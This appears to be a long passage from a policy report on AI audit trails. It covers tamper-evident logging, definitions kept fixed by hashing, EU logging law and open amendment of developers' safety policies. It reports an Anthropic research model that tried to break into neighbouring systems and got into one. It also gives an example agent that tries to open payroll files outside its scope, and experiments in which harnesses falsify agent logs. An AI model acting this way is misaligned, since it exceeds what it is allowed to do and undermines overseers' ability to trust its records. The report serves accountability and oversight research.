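Courts have already dealt with machine records that only one side could obtain or understand. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, the car sent a file of crash data to Tesla and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs' expert recovered evidence from the car's computer that Tesla had received the file, and the company then found it.

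In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation plus punitive damages came to about $243 million. The company denied that it had hidden the data deliberately. The data helped establish what the car had detected, but not how to divide the blame. The driver had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system, and had looked away to find his phone. The jury still had to decide whether Tesla should have designed the system to prevent such misuse.

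The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators because Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed money missing. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The operators could not see most of the data that might have provided that evidence.

In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that software faults could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

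A Horizon shortfall was the difference between two figures, one of which the software had calculated. Prosecutors treated it as evidence that a person had taken money. A fuller log would have needed to identify who made each change, including Fujitsu's staff, and list the known faults in the software version running at the time. Branch operators would also have needed access to the log and someone independent to explain it.

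### The minimum entry

The table sets out ten fields that an entry about an AI agent should contain, and uses them to repair the 14:02 entry.

| Field | What to record | Repaired entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone of the event | 4 March 2026, 14:02:17 UTC |
| Actor | The agent and run, and the person or system that started it | Agent-7, run 5518, started by an employee in the finance team |
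| Input | The instructions and material the agent received | "Summarise February travel costs"; full text stored separately |
| Output | What the agent produced or told the user | "I could not open one of the files" |
| Tool call | The action attempted and, separately, its result | Tried to read payroll.xlsx; permission filter refused; no data returned |
| Model version | The exact model and settings | Build 4.2.1, settings file 88 |
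| Policy version | The rules in force, including the agent's permitted scope | Access policy 12; travel tasks may not use payroll files |
| Schema version | The definitions that apply to this entry | Schema 3; "blocked" means attempted and stopped by a safeguard |
| Human decision | Who decided what, and when | Duty engineer allowed the run to continue at 14:20 |
| Reason recorded at the time | The decision-maker's explanation, before the outcome was known | "Agent followed an old link in the travel folder. No data exposed." |

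The metric specified earlier includes blocked attempts, so run 5518 counts as a violation even if the engineer was right to let it continue.

The tool-call field needs separate entries for an attempt and its result because people easily confuse the two. Anthropic at first wrote that its internal research model had penetrated several neighbouring systems. A day later it corrected this to say that the model had tried to enter several and succeeded with one.

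A product name is not enough to identify a model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. It released the version without those exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and later called removing them a mistake. If a test result is labelled only "Mythos 5", readers might not be able to tell which version produced it.

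The policy field should contain instructions that a reviewer can apply later. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the second sentence is false, but a reviewer can still use the first to determine that the model crossed a boundary by going online. The log should also include the result of testing the connection, since a settings file may describe only what the engineers intended.

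The reason field matters most when someone dismisses a warning. In 2026 Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so those exercises stayed in use too long. A short explanation for each dismissal lets a second reviewer check the judgement without guessing the reason. If a model wrote the explanation, the log should mark it as the model's statement, because the stated reason may not be the actual cause of the dismissal.

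Anyone who changes a label later should add a new entry with a name, date and reason, and leave the old entry in place. The schema also needs separate values for "nothing happened", "not recorded" and "unknown". If the logging system sends a short signal every minute, even when no agent is running, reviewers can tell a quiet hour from a logging failure. Hash chains and trusted timestamps can help show that an entry is unchanged, but they don't make an ambiguous entry clearer.

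### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes many uses of AI in hiring, credit, education and policing. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article requires logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For most other systems, it does not list individual fields.

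Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to keep the logs under their control for the same minimum period, monitor how the system operates, and assign competent people to oversee it.

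These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

People could still dispute the meaning of a log that satisfies Article 12, because the article doesn't expressly require a schema version or a reason for each human decision. Article 13 helps to some extent by requiring the provider's instructions to explain, where relevant, how users can collect, store and interpret the logs. But these provisions would not normally cover a developer's internal tests of a general-purpose model, so they would not have required better records of the runs that Anthropic reviewed.

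The six-month minimum may also be too short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, about seven months later. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

Fuller logs contain more personal information. A prompt to a workplace agent may include medical details, salaries or private messages, and the EU's data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, for no longer than they need it. A developer can keep the full text in a restricted store and put a reference to it in the main log. It can also delete the text sooner, as long as staff can suspend deletion when an event is under investigation. However, once the text is deleted, reviewers may be unable to interpret entries that depended on it.

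Storage often costs less than review. Anthropic's wider search limited the review work with a first scan that passed on only about 2% of the transcripts for closer reading. But that scan looked for signs of internet access, and a first-pass filter can find only what its designers thought to look for. Cost is a good reason to store less about low-risk tasks, such as correcting spelling, but a much weaker one when an agent can change files, spend money or reach the internet.

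Companies may worry most about legal exposure. A frank note such as "we released this before the test finished" could become the main evidence in a lawsuit. Staff who expect lawyers to read their reasons may write something bland or discuss the decision by phone instead. A short form with a fixed question, such as "What evidence did you rely on?", can reduce this problem but will not eliminate it.

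Missing records also carry risks, as the Tesla case shows. US federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit. This mainly affects records that existed, so a company may still do better by never creating any. Voluntary logging therefore puts a careful developer at a disadvantage against one that records little. A law requiring all developers to keep the same minimum fields would reduce that disadvantage, and regulators could limit the loss of privacy by applying the requirement only to agents that can cause serious harm.

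## Making records and definitions tamper-evident

A complete log entry with a clear schema helps a reviewer only if nobody has secretly changed either one. Cryptography can expose such changes with little computation. Developers mostly use it to protect log entries, but it works equally well for scopes, policies and metrics. If outsiders can check which definition was in force on a given date, a developer will find it harder to claim later that the definition was always different.

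### Hashes and chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any file into a short fingerprint, its *hash*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or an entire AI model. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

In a *hash chain*, the logging software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. The table uses a toy function that a reader can check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds 17 times the new entry, adds 7, and keeps the last three digits. The entries are weekly counts of flagged agent runs, and the first uses 0 as its previous hash.

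| Week | Flagged runs | Original hash | Hash if week 2 changes from 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 058 | 058 |
| 2 | 5 | 890 | 822 |
| 3 | 2 | 631 | 523 |
| 4 | 4 | 636 | 288 |

If an employee changes week 2 from 5 to 1, its hash should be 822, but the log still contains 890, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong. If the employee replaces that hash too, week 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every later hash. (The toy function would not stop a real attacker, because changing 5 to 1,005 leaves all the hashes the same. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.)

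A hash chain protects its last entry less well, since no later hash depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. Their plain chain exposed the changes at nine positions and missed those at the end of the log.

### Proving one entry among a million

A reviewer needs the whole log to check a chain. The check is fast. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) verified a chain of 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds. But a developer may not want to hand over an entire confidential log to prove that one entry is genuine.

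A *Merkle tree* solves this problem. For a log of four entries, the software hashes each entry, giving a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. It hashes g and h together to get a single *root*, k, which depends on every entry.

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the developer shows the reviewer that entry along with d and g. The reviewer hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get h, and combines g with h. If the result equals the published root, the entry was in the log. This *inclusion proof* contains two hashes, d and g, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 2^20 (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The reviewer doesn't see any of the other entries.

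A *consistency proof* shows that the only changes to a log were new entries added at the end. IETF's *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, gives an example in which a log grows from four entries to seven. The first four entries produce the root hash k, the three new ones produce the hash l, and the new root is the hash of k and l. A reader who kept k needs only l to check that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. For a log of about a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

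### Outside timestamps and witnesses

An operator that controls the whole log can change an entry, recompute everything after it and present a consistent record. In the toy example, the final hash would change from 636 to 288, but only someone who had kept the original 636 would notice. The operator therefore has to give its latest hash or root to someone it does not control.

A timestamp service is the simplest option. The operator sends it a hash of the log, and the service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The service never receives the log itself. *RFC 3161*, an internet standard, has long defined the format. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists such services among the alternatives to recording hashes on a blockchain.

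A timestamp proves that a version existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. An operator could timestamp two versions on the same day, then show one to a regulator and the other to a customer. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that neither can detect this *split view* without learning what the other has seen. It proposes *witnesses*, outside parties that compare versions on everyone's behalf.

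A witness stores the latest root it has signed. When the operator sends a new root, the witness signs it only if a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. With several witnesses, readers can require a minimum number of signatures. If there are 15 witnesses and a root needs 10 signatures, two conflicting versions would need 20 in total, so at least 5 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If a root needs only 8 signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough to get both versions accepted.

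The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 devices that trusted custodians look after, but says a single team operates it. An AI developer's log might instead have a regulator, an auditor and several universities as witnesses.

Developers would not have to build most of this themselves. Filippo Valsorda describes how to use public tools to add a witnessed log to a service for looking up encryption keys. The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) would build outside signatures into website certificates.

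An operator can also publish its roots on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. A developer and its regulator usually can agree on someone, so a timestamp service or a witnessed log should be enough.

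With any of these methods, the operator can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last outside copy. If it sends out a root every evening, staff who learn of an incident at noon have until then to change the morning's entries. If it sends one after every 100 events and records one event per second, they have at most 100 seconds. Somebody also has to notice when an expected root arrives late.

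### Missing and false entries

Witnesses check that a log has only grown, not that its entries are true or complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay* (2026) with *harnesses*, the programs that run AI agents, carry out their tool calls and usually write the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of these it left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

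Logs can also be missing entries even when no one has been dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example because it contains several tool calls. When it does, it records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with the unmodified software, and the logs looked complete.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no analysis of an agent's own log can rule out missing entries. In one possible history, an agent sends two authorised emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unauthorised email but doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so a reviewer who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. Signatures and witnesses don't help, because the unauthorised email never enters the log.

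The partial remedy is a second record that the agent and its harness can't control. For emails, this could be the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, and the processes that the harness started. When they compared this record with the harness's log, they found all 28 falsified records.

A harness can also put false data into the second record. In another experiment, a modified harness changed failed test results to passes before the model or the log received them, so the false results also entered the ledger of model traffic. But the ledger had separately recorded whether each test program ended with an error, which exposed the changes in all 11 runs with a failed test.

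This works only if the company running the ledger is honest. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls and found no differences. But when a developer tests its own model, it is both the provider and the operator, so those copies would not be independent. An outside reviewer would have to keep the second record or receive its hashes as the test proceeds. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

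### Attaching definitions to entries

The repaired log entry in the previous section referred to "Schema 3" and "Access policy 12", but someone could later edit the policy without changing its number. If the entry also contains a hash of the exact policy, the edited version won't match the hash.

| Definition | What to hash | Example of a change this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Log schema | The file that defines every field | "Blocked" no longer includes attempts that a safeguard stopped |
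| Policy | The full text, including its scope and exceptions | Travel tasks may now use payroll files that are linked from a travel folder |
| Metric | The code, its settings and the versions of other software it needs | The code divides by tool calls instead of runs |
| Model | The model file and settings | Staff used a different model under the same name |

Four hashes add 128 bytes to each entry, or 128 megabytes per million entries. A developer can save space by listing the four hashes in one file and putting only that file's hash in each entry. After amending a definition, the developer puts the updated file's hash in new entries and leaves earlier entries unchanged.

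The developer must also keep the original files containing the definitions, because nobody can recover a policy from its hash, and even converting a document to another format changes the hash. If an outside AI model scores the answers, hashing the developer's own code isn't enough, because the provider may update the model without changing its name.

The hash should come from the file the software actually uses. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that records decisions about whether an AI request complies with a policy. It hashes the policy file it uses to make each decision, so the requesting program can't label the decision with a different policy. Someone who replaced RuntimeGuard itself could still get around this.

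### Committing to a secret plan

Before a test, a developer can publish a hash of its scope and analysis plan and have an outside service timestamp it. Publishing the plan itself would be simpler, but might let the team training the model prepare for the test. A *commitment* keeps the plan secret for now and lets everyone check it later:

1. The evaluator writes the final plan and generates 32 random bytes.
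2. It hashes the random bytes and the plan together, and publishes the hash.
3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the plan and the random bytes.
5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the two hashes.

Without the random bytes, an outsider may be able to guess the plan. If the plan is a standard form whose only secret is a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100%, there are only 100 possible documents. A laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. With 32 random bytes, each of those documents has 2^256 possible hashes, far too many to try.

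Dai and colleagues' study shows why it matters when a plan was written. One of their checks looked for text that appeared in a harness's log but not in the independent ledger. Harnesses legitimately add some text of their own, so the researchers had to exempt it. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After they read the logs and added more exemptions, it flagged one.

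A reader could not tell from this whether the new exemptions were sensible or had merely been fitted to those logs. The researchers then published their rules, with hashes, before 84 new runs. This time the check flagged none of the unaltered logs, and together with a second check it found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The exemptions were reasonable, but showing this required committing to the rules in advance and testing them on new data.

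A developer can abuse secret commitments by making several and opening only one. If it seals ten plans and reveals the one its model passed, it has the same freedom as a developer that chooses among ten readings afterwards. In the earlier calculation, that freedom raised a violator's chance of passing from 5% to about 40%.

A public register can limit this by accepting only one sealed plan for each evaluation and setting a deadline for opening it. A plan still sealed after the deadline would count as a failed test. Regulators would have to ignore plans outside the register, since a developer could seal any number of those.

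The developer might also run the test privately before committing to a plan. A timestamp shows when the plan existed, but not what the developer already knew. An outside evaluator can prevent this by withholding the test questions until the commitment is public.

### Four systems for AI audit trails

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI, including RuntimeGuard-AI V2 and Nakrani's AuditWeave. The Agent Flight Recorder, from Bindschaedler and colleagues, records what an agent proposed, which policy checks it passed, who approved the action and what happened. LLM audit trails, from Ojewale and colleagues, cover a model's whole lifecycle, from its training data to incidents after release.

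| System | Main protection | What it leaves open | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Hash chain | The operator can rebuild the whole chain | 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for a plain list |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Policy hash, signed receipts and linked Merkle trees | The operator can keep two histories | 142 microseconds, or 16 milliseconds if it saves to disk first |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle trees and roots on a public blockchain | Actions can bypass the recorder | 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging |
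| LLM audit trails | Hash chain that includes approvals and waivers | Outside timestamps are optional | "Modest", according to its developers |

These times are medians or averages from different computers and workloads, so they don't show which system is fastest. Most are negligible compared with the time an AI model takes to respond, which is often a second or more. Storage use is also small, with the Flight Recorder using 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log.

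RuntimeGuard's slower setting is the main exception. It waits for each record to be saved to disk before the agent can act, which reduced the system's capacity from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. Without this wait, a crash can erase the evidence of an action that has already happened. The setting may be too slow for a large chat service, but an extra 16 milliseconds per action seems acceptable for an agent that can delete files or spend money. RuntimeGuard's receipts include the setting used, so a reviewer knows whether a record could have disappeared.

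The Flight Recorder is the best protected against an operator that rewrites past logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten alternative versions of a log, and the system detected all of them by comparing their roots with those on the blockchain, but detected none without the blockchain. Most of the events they used were synthetic.

LLM audit trails have weaker protection by default but capture more of what a reviewer needs to interpret a decision. An entry can record that a manager waived a safety requirement, why, for which users and until when. An organisation can also require an approval entry before any entry that records a deployment. A developer could combine these records with an outside timestamp or witnesses with little extra effort.

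### Evaluations in secure hardware

A log entry may contain a model's hash even though the test used a different model. RuntimeGuard, for example, does not check the model identity that another program gives it. Secure hardware can provide better evidence. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. The processor can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, identifying the software it loaded there.

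Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested an AI model inside a protected environment. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test questions, so neither sees the other's files. The environment decrypts the files, runs the test and publishes the score in a public log. The attestation links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

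An attested test is evidence that a particular calculation took place, whereas a hash alone shows only that a file existed. Attestation should also make it harder to run a test many times and publish the best score. Each new environment generates its own key, and the auditor has to encrypt the questions for that key, so the auditor can count the attempts.

The 2025 prototype was slow and expensive. It ran on ordinary processors because the chosen hardware did not support GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. This raised the cost about 22 times, and the protected environment roughly doubled it again, to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of about five times on suitable GPUs.

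They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. The system can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, but a developer shouldn't present one model's score as the other's.

Newer hardware can attest a processor and a GPU together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that this takes about 1.2 seconds, so the attestation step adds little time to a long evaluation. Reviewers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such environments. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that reviewers also need an up-to-date list of approved software to compare with the attestation. Attestation does not make the score from a poor test more meaningful.

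### Vague rules and deletion duties

Cryptography can't make a vague rule clear. A hash of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have proved that the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards had not changed since April 2025, but nobody claimed the wording had changed. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a policy that an agent "discloses no identifying information". A reviewer with a complete log still has to decide what counts as identifying.

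Good drafting is the main remedy, but commitments can help a little. When a developer publishes a rule, it can also commit to its confidential drafting notes and examples. If OpenAI had done this, it could have opened the notes in February 2026 to show whether it had always meant long-range autonomy to be a condition. The notes would need to be in a register like the one for test plans. Otherwise, a company could seal two sets of notes that supported opposite meanings and later open whichever one suited it.

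Duties to delete personal data cause a different problem, because removing data from an ordinary hash chain breaks it. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the full content of each entry, storing it separately, and building the chain from hashes of the content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. Reviewers can still verify the rest of the chain, but they can no longer read the erased content.

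Hashes can reveal personal data. Someone could find a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match, unless the system had added random bytes before hashing and later deleted them along with the content. In the Flight Recorder, an operator that deletes the encryption key to one event can generate it again from the key to the whole batch, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that these measures satisfy EU data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the remaining details can still identify someone.

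## Changing definitions and correcting records openly

Cryptography can show that a developer changed a definition, but not whether the change was justified. Some changes are necessary because models become too capable for existing tests, drafters discover that a phrase has two meanings, or experience shows that a limit was too strict or too lax. A developer that never amended its rules would probably end up reinterpreting them instead, which is harder for outsiders to notice.

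### A procedure for amendments

A developer that wants to change a rule, scope or metric should take six steps:

1. Give the new version a number, an announcement date and a later date on which it takes effect.
2. Publish a marked comparison that shows every deletion and addition.
3. Explain the reason, and disclose which results staff had already seen and which decisions were pending.
4. Apply the new version only from its effective date, so that earlier verdicts stand.
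5. Report results under both versions for a period, such as a year.
6. Keep the original online, with a notice that links to the new version.

The developer in the earlier example promised to keep unauthorised actions to no more than 2% of its agent runs, and it has 1,000 runs each quarter. After exceeding that limit in the first quarter, it decides to stop counting blocked attempts. It announces on 10 April that the change will take effect on 1 July.

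| Quarter | Flagged runs | Of which blocked | Old rule | New rule | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 24 | 6 | 2.4% | 1.8% | Fail (old rule) |
| April–June | 22 | 5 | 2.2% | 1.7% | Fail (old rule) |
| July–September | 26 | 9 | 2.6% | 1.7% | Pass (new rule) |
| October–December | 31 | 14 | 3.1% | 1.7% | Pass (new rule) |

Under the new rule alone, the rate looks steady from April. Counting by the old rule as well shows that the agents attempted more and more forbidden actions, and that the safeguards stopped the additional ones. A reader may still prefer the new rule, but would want to know about this trend.

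The developer waits until July because its staff have already seen some of the second quarter's results by 10 April. Calculating both figures takes almost no effort if the log still identifies blocked attempts. If the old test no longer works, the developer can run the new one on an older model whose score on the old test is known, to give readers some basis for comparison.

Amendments that loosen a rule shortly before a decision need an extra safeguard. One option is to keep applying the old rule to any model already in training or testing when the developer announces the change. A stricter rule can take effect immediately.

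Developers sometimes avoid these steps by calling a change a clarification. They can test that label by applying the old and new wordings to past and pending cases and a few invented ones. If any result differs, they should treat the change as an amendment. OpenAI's February 2026 note on misalignment safeguards would count as an amendment, because the two readings led to different results for GPT-5.3-Codex.

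### Anthropic's record of its own changes

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date and to record the differences in a changelog. It also keeps the earlier versions on a web page. The table shows which updates had a marked comparison there in late May 2026.

| Version | Effective date | Marked comparison | One of the changes |
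|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | Regular evaluations every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | No commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Fewer insider threats within the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | New wording for the AI research threshold |
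| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Power for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

The two largest revisions, 2.0 and 3.0, have no marked comparison. A line-by-line comparison of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed every earlier commitment and said whether it had kept, changed or dropped it.

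Readers also need the policy's own changelog, not just the short notes on the web page. The note for Version 2.1 describes "minor updates" and doesn't mention the dropped commitment. Anthropic disclosed it in the changelog, explaining that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. For Version 3.1, the web page presents the new threshold wording as a clarification, while Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog.

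When Anthropic amended its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had broken some of the existing rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it relaxed several of the requirements in the new version. Anthropic was right to record the lapses as violations of the old rules rather than treat them as compliant under the new ones. But if a developer loosens every rule it breaks, its rules will eventually require only what it already does.

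Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals. By April it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for running the projects. Anthropic promises to keep old roadmaps online and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Readers can compare the old roadmaps with the current one and ask whether a missing goal was achieved or abandoned.

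The change in Version 3.3 shows why results under both definitions matter. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain threat actors, but Anthropic narrowed it to AI that can substitute for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give relevant threat actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. They may therefore have met the old one. Anthropic gave readers enough information to suspect this, but it would have been clearer to report a separate result for each definition.

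### A security standard narrowed before a release

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The earlier security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so it no longer covered a skilled employee who planned to steal a model for money.

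Anthropic gave two reasons in the changelog. The biological threats that ASL-3 addresses would require many people to have access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that too few employees could steal a model to add much to the risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself. The argument about biological threats is weaker if a thief publishes the stolen model, because anyone with suitable hardware could then run it without safeguards.

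Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic had dated, marked and explained the change, so this was an open amendment rather than a reinterpretation. However, the reasons it gave do not explain why it reached this conclusion a week before the release. It also did not state in the changelog whether its security already met the old standard. If its security did, the amendment made no difference to Opus 4, but otherwise it removed an obstacle to the release.

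Under a rule that protects pending decisions, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard for Opus 4 or announce an exception. By announcing an exception, it would have told readers that the model fell short of the original promise, and by how much.

### The 2026 rewrite

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model.

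Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and biological tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels, since a RAND report had described the strongest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

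Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels, which the old policy had left largely undefined, in a way that made compliance easy. It rejected this because it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Under such definitions, readers would have seen the same names and apparently the same promises, but those promises would have required much less of the company.

The main criticism is that people had relied on the commitment to pause. Anthropic had wanted them to, since it hoped the policy would inform legislation and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. Anthropic says both happened to some extent. Mowshowitz's point that commitments are meant to hold under pressure also applies, and critics could reasonably conclude that Anthropic withdrew this one just as it was becoming difficult to keep.

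Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, answered part of this criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the policy had always been open to revision and had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

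Defenders of the rewrite can also argue that open revision is better than silent breach, because employees, customers and legislators can respond to a change they know about. The timing was also better than in May 2025, because Anthropic made the change before it reached the higher levels and still described a one-sided pause as a situation that "has not yet arisen". These are good reasons to prefer the rewrite to a generous reading of the old text, but they don't fully address the concerns of people who relied on the old promise. If a developer can withdraw a commitment at any time, outsiders should treat it as a statement of current plans. A developer that wants to offer more could promise a year's notice before it weakens a core commitment.

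### Reviewing the original and the revision

An outside reviewer often sends criticism to a developer before publishing it. If the developer then corrects its report and the reviewer updates the review to match, readers may never learn about the original mistake. METR avoided this when it assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about automated research. METR (2026) published one review of the report as it received it and another that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both reviews include an appendix on the differences, and METR recommends that readers use the original.

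In its updated review, METR still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The expected changes could correct errors such as the miscounted staff survey, but could not make the underlying evidence much stronger.

METR (2026) had used the same method in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately. In both cases it expected the final public text to match the revised version in content, though perhaps not word for word, and promised to review further if any difference affected its opinion. Publishing a hash of each reviewed file would make such differences easier to find.

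This matters more when a review takes a long time. Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, and METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two of the report's sections, dated 20 October and 5 November. If a developer edited a report before the review appeared and did not keep the original, readers could not tell which text the reviewer had criticised.

### Restating a risk rating

In the August report, Anthropic corrected its earlier assessment of biological risk. The company uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record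 of what the classifiers would have flagged.

Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message people sent through these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, or deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

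Even if none of the 30 sampled transcripts showed misuse, up to about 9% of the 378 still could have, at 95% confidence. Anthropic acknowledged that a contractor could probably have hired a malicious person as a red-teamer before April 2026, so misuse would be easiest to disguise in these transcripts. A company of Anthropic's size could have read all 378 with modest effort.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk as very low, when it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August, it changed the February rating to low. This is a restatement because the gap already existed in February, unknown to Anthropic. The company also said that discovering the gap made other unknown gaps more likely.

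The same report raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but that was a new rating for a later period. Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty. A reader who saw only "very low" and "low" could easily confuse the two changes.

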